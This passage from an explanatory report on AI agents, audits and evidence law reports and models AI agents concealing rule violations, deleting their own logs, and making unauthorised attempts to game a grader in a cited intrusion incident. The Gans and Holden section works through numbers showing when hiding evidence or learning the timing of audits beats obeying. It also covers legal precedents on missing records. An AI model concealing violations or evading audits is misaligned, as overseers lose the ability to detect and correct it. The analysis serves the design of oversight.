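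The law also has difficulty assigning blame for what an AI system does. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent can't have criminal intent because it is an artificial entity. In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) consider cases where an AI system, despite its designers' best efforts, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Nobody can legitimately be punished in such cases, so they look to deterrence instead of blame.

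An operator can run copies of an agent in a sealed environment, vary whether a false record would help it, and count how often it writes one. If false records are much more common when they help the agent, the operator knows enough to restrict it without settling whether it has intentions.

### Can random audits deter concealment?

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that can break a rule and hide the evidence. The two economists published it in October 2026 as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, before peer review. It mainly examines whether the company that trains an agent can make obedience the agent's best choice through rare random audits and large penalties.

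In simplified notation, breaking the rule is worthwhile for the agent if

G − k − q × d × S > 0

G is the extra reward for breaking the rule, k is the agent's loss from hiding the violation, q is the probability of an audit, d is the probability that an audit exposes the violation, and S is the penalty. The agent picks the amount of concealment that leaves it best off. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the mortgage assistant's training would give it an extra reward of 10 for saving a forbidden note, and it has three options.

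| Concealment | Cost, k | Chance that an audit exposes it, d | (G − k) / d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 11.1 |
| Partial | 3 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Thorough | 6 | 0.20 | 20 |

If the penalty is 50 and the bank audits 10% of sessions, the assistant does best by saving the note openly, for a net reward of 10 − 0.10 × 0.90 × 50 = 5.5. The bank then has a 9% chance of catching it. If the bank audits 30% of sessions, saving the note openly yields 10 − 0.30 × 0.90 × 50 = −3.5, but thorough concealment still yields 10 − 6 − 0.30 × 0.20 × 50 = 1. With concealment, the chance that the bank catches it falls to 6%.

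Tripling the audits therefore cut the catch rate by a third. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads agents that still violate to conceal more. Those agents can also do more harm to third parties. If a bank saw fewer violations after increasing its audits, it couldn't tell from that number alone whether its assistant was obeying the rules or hiding violations better.

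Audits are frequent enough to remove the benefit of breaking the rule when q is at least the largest value in the last column divided by S, which is 20 / 50, or 40%. If the bank could raise the penalty to 2,000, auditing 1% of sessions would be enough. An employer can't fine an employee without limit, but a company that trains an AI agent writes the scoring rule and can make the penalty as large as it likes.

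Rare audits deter every type of agent in the model only under three conditions, and the example shows why each matters.

- **Evidence survives concealment.** If thorough concealment erased everything, d would be zero and the assistant would keep a net reward of 4, whatever the penalty or number of audits.
- **The agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming.** If it could find out at a cost of 2, it could break the rule only when there was no audit. Its expected reward would be (1 − q) × 10 − 2, which is positive unless the bank audits at least 80% of sessions. A larger penalty wouldn't change that figure.
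- **The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward.** If the assistant could lose only the 10 it had gained, the required audit rate would be 20 / 10, or 200%, which is impossible.

If an agent can erase the evidence, the company can instead reduce what the agent gains from breaking the rule. Suppose the assistant can't complete a task legitimately, and the bank gives it a reward of 5 for stopping and saying so. Breaking the rule then earns it only 5 extra, down from 10. It would lose more than that by concealing the violation thoroughly, so erasing the evidence is no longer worthwhile, and auditing about 11% of sessions deters the other two options.

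Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain the Hugging Face intrusion. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Stopping earned nothing, and the penalty the agents expected was disqualification, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. Agents that believed they had already been disqualified had nothing more to lose. OpenAI had also fixed the grader in advance, which made it worth the agents' effort to investigate. Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived, and that the problems were the size of the penalty and the timing of the audit choice.

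This explanation fits METR's finding that the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, but the model was built with the incident in mind, so the fit is not an independent test. The model also assumes that an agent correctly understands the odds of an audit and acts to get the highest score. Real training is less exact, as Cursor found when Composer learned to ask questions to avoid a penalty. Gans and Holden acknowledge that writing a larger penalty into an objective may not change which action an agent prefers. They add that an agent may give up nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the company's own computers. In the example, that would raise the required audit rate from 40% to 100%.

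A field experiment with people gives some support for keeping inspections unpredictable. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports on Chilean fish vendors who sold hake during a seasonal ban. Mystery shoppers checked for sales by trying to buy it. Compared with areas that had no programme, unpredictable inspections reduced visible sales of fresh hake by about 24 percentage points. Predictable inspections reduced them by 9 points, which is too small a reduction to distinguish from chance. Infrequent inspections reduced sales by 20 points and frequent ones by 6, probably because vendors who saw more inspections learned faster how to evade them. The margins of error are wide, and fish vendors are not AI agents, but an operator should at least consider that an agent also learns something about audits each time it is audited.

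### The Post Office Horizon judgments

One of the courts' worst failures with unreliable records involved Horizon, an accounting system that people could change remotely. Fujitsu built it, and Britain's Post Office introduced it in its branches around 2000. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the subpostmasters had little access to the records that might have provided it.

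For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter branch accounts from outside the branch. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, some inserted transactions looked as though the subpostmaster had made them. He also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. For several years, Fujitsu's logs recorded when its most privileged users logged on and off but not what they changed.

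That trial was about Horizon in general, so the judgment didn't establish the cause of each claimant's shortfall. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, after finding that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in 2024.

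Horizon combined two faults from the table. Its bugs recorded shortfalls that had not happened, and its thin logs of privileged access lacked information that should have explained what did. An engineer repairing an account could insert a transaction under the wrong name without intending to frame anyone. The bank's harness could create the same confusion if it logged the assistant's notes under the name of whichever customer was talking.

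### Adverse inference in US courts

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. In US federal courts, the main rule for electronic records is Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that some appeals courts allowed an adverse inference for mere negligence before the rule's current version took effect in December 2015. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes the new rule as a single national standard.

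The text, quoted in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, leads a court through these questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it was involved in a lawsuit or should have expected one?
2. Did the information disappear because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through further requests for evidence?
4. If so, did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?

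If there was harm but no such intent, the court may order only what is necessary to cure the harm. If there was intent, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the party responsible.

In its note, reprinted by e-Discovery Team, the committee that drafted the rule justified it on the grounds that the threat of severe sanctions had led companies to spend too much on keeping data. The Bayesian calculation also supports the rule. If a company loses records often, a particular loss is weak evidence of what they contained, so an inference based on negligence alone would often be wrong. But the rule also partly protects a company with poor logging from the strongest sanctions, because the company can point to its other gaps.

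Courts can infer intent from circumstances. National Law Review's *Rule 37 in Action* (2025) discusses *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit after the plaintiff deleted text messages. The court considered the timing of the destruction, whether the party took active steps to destroy evidence, and whether it kept some messages but not others. An investigator could look for the same signs in an agent's log.

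The rule fits an agent's deletions poorly because it depends on what the party to the lawsuit intended. If the mortgage assistant deleted part of its log and nobody at the bank knew, a court might find that the bank had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the log, but it would have trouble finding that the bank meant to deprive the customer of evidence. The court might then order only measures to cure the harm to the customer. The outcome could be different if the bank had already been warned that its assistant deleted records and had not revoked its permission to do so.

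Rule 37(e) also applies only to information that a party has lost. A bank that never logged the assistant's memory has no log to lose, so it could face less risk under the rule than a bank that kept a log and mishandled it. Any duty to create the log has to come from other law.

### Recovered data in Benavides v. Tesla

A company may also believe, or claim, that it has no record when one exists. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

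Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla and accused it of losing or hiding data and video from the seconds before the crash. They hired a forensic expert, who recovered the data. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there. Either poor record-keeping or deliberate concealment could explain why Tesla didn't produce the data, and the recovery alone doesn't show which it was.

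In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors also heard evidence about Autopilot itself and how Tesla had described it, so the size of the award doesn't show how much weight they gave to the missing data.

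Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, so the verdict could still change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending and includes a brief the Chamber filed in July in support of Tesla.

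The strongest measures in Rule 37(e) apply only when lost information can't be restored or replaced, so they don't readily fit data that an expert has recovered. The recovered data was also more useful to the jury than an inference would have been, because it showed what the car had recorded. The bank therefore has reason to search backups, suppliers' systems and the machines themselves before it tells a customer or a regulator that no record exists.

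### The presumption of defect in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* gives claimants more help when a manufacturer controls the evidence. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves that it was not.

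Suppose an AI heating controller changes its own settings and a house burns down. The owner shows that the fire started at the boiler and asks for the controller's log. If the manufacturer has the log and refuses to hand it over, the court presumes that the controller was defective, whether or not the manufacturer intended to hide anything. The owner may still have to prove that the defect caused the fire, although the court also presumes this if the damage is typical of the defect.

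The case is harder when no log ever existed, because there is nothing to disclose. But Article 10 also presumes a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. The EU AI Act's logging duty doesn't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so for at least a year this presumption would have to rely on another logging requirement.

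Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This rule could help a person challenge a system whose workings they can't inspect, whereas the subpostmasters faced a presumption that Horizon was right. A gap in the log wouldn't be enough to show that a defect is likely.

The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale when deciding whether it was defective. According to the European Parliament's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. A bank that heavily altered a supplier's AI system could therefore take on the supplier's liability.

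These rules would give the mortgage assistant's customers little protection, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of an unsuitable mortgage. A customer would have to rely on financial regulation, contract law or negligence.

### What to do about a gap

When the bank discovers the two-hour gap in June, it should preserve the evidence before it repairs anything. A restart could erase a patch that exists only in working memory, and restoring the old memory store could overwrite the one note that explains the gap. The bank can put the assistant in read-only mode, or take it offline if the risk to customers is serious, while staff copy the log, notes, harness, settings and contents of working memory. They should hash the copies and send the hashes to a witness. They should also suspend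 automatic deletion and ask the model provider to do the same, because traces elsewhere may expire within 30 days.

The assistant shouldn't have access to these copies, and it shouldn't be the only one investigating the gap in its own log. The bank should also keep a copy of the suspect version that investigators can run in isolation, which METR didn't have for OpenAI's research model.

Next, the bank restores the last version it tested, including the weights, prompts, settings, tools, harness and notes. Restoring only some of them could leave the change in place, as in Tallam's experiment. The bank can check and reload notes saved since that version if they have complete log entries, and set aside the rest. If the investigation suggests that an intruder was present before the last test, the bank has to go back to an older copy or rebuild the affected parts from trusted sources.

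The restored version then needs a new test, in case one of the copies was incomplete. The bank can run the same test on the suspect version in isolation. If the answers differ, staff can swap one part at a time to find the cause. If the answers match, any unlogged change probably had no large effect on the behaviour the test covers, though staff still have to check individual customers' notes.

The bank should disclose the gap even if it doesn't yet know the cause. At 10,000 conversations a day, a two-hour gap covers about 830 on average. The bank can tell its regulator and the affected customers when the gap began and ended, which records it has lost, what the assistant could do during that time, and when the bank will report again. Saying "We found no evidence of harm" would be misleading if the evidence would have been in the missing part of the log. The bank should also tell anyone relying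 on its March certificate about the gap.
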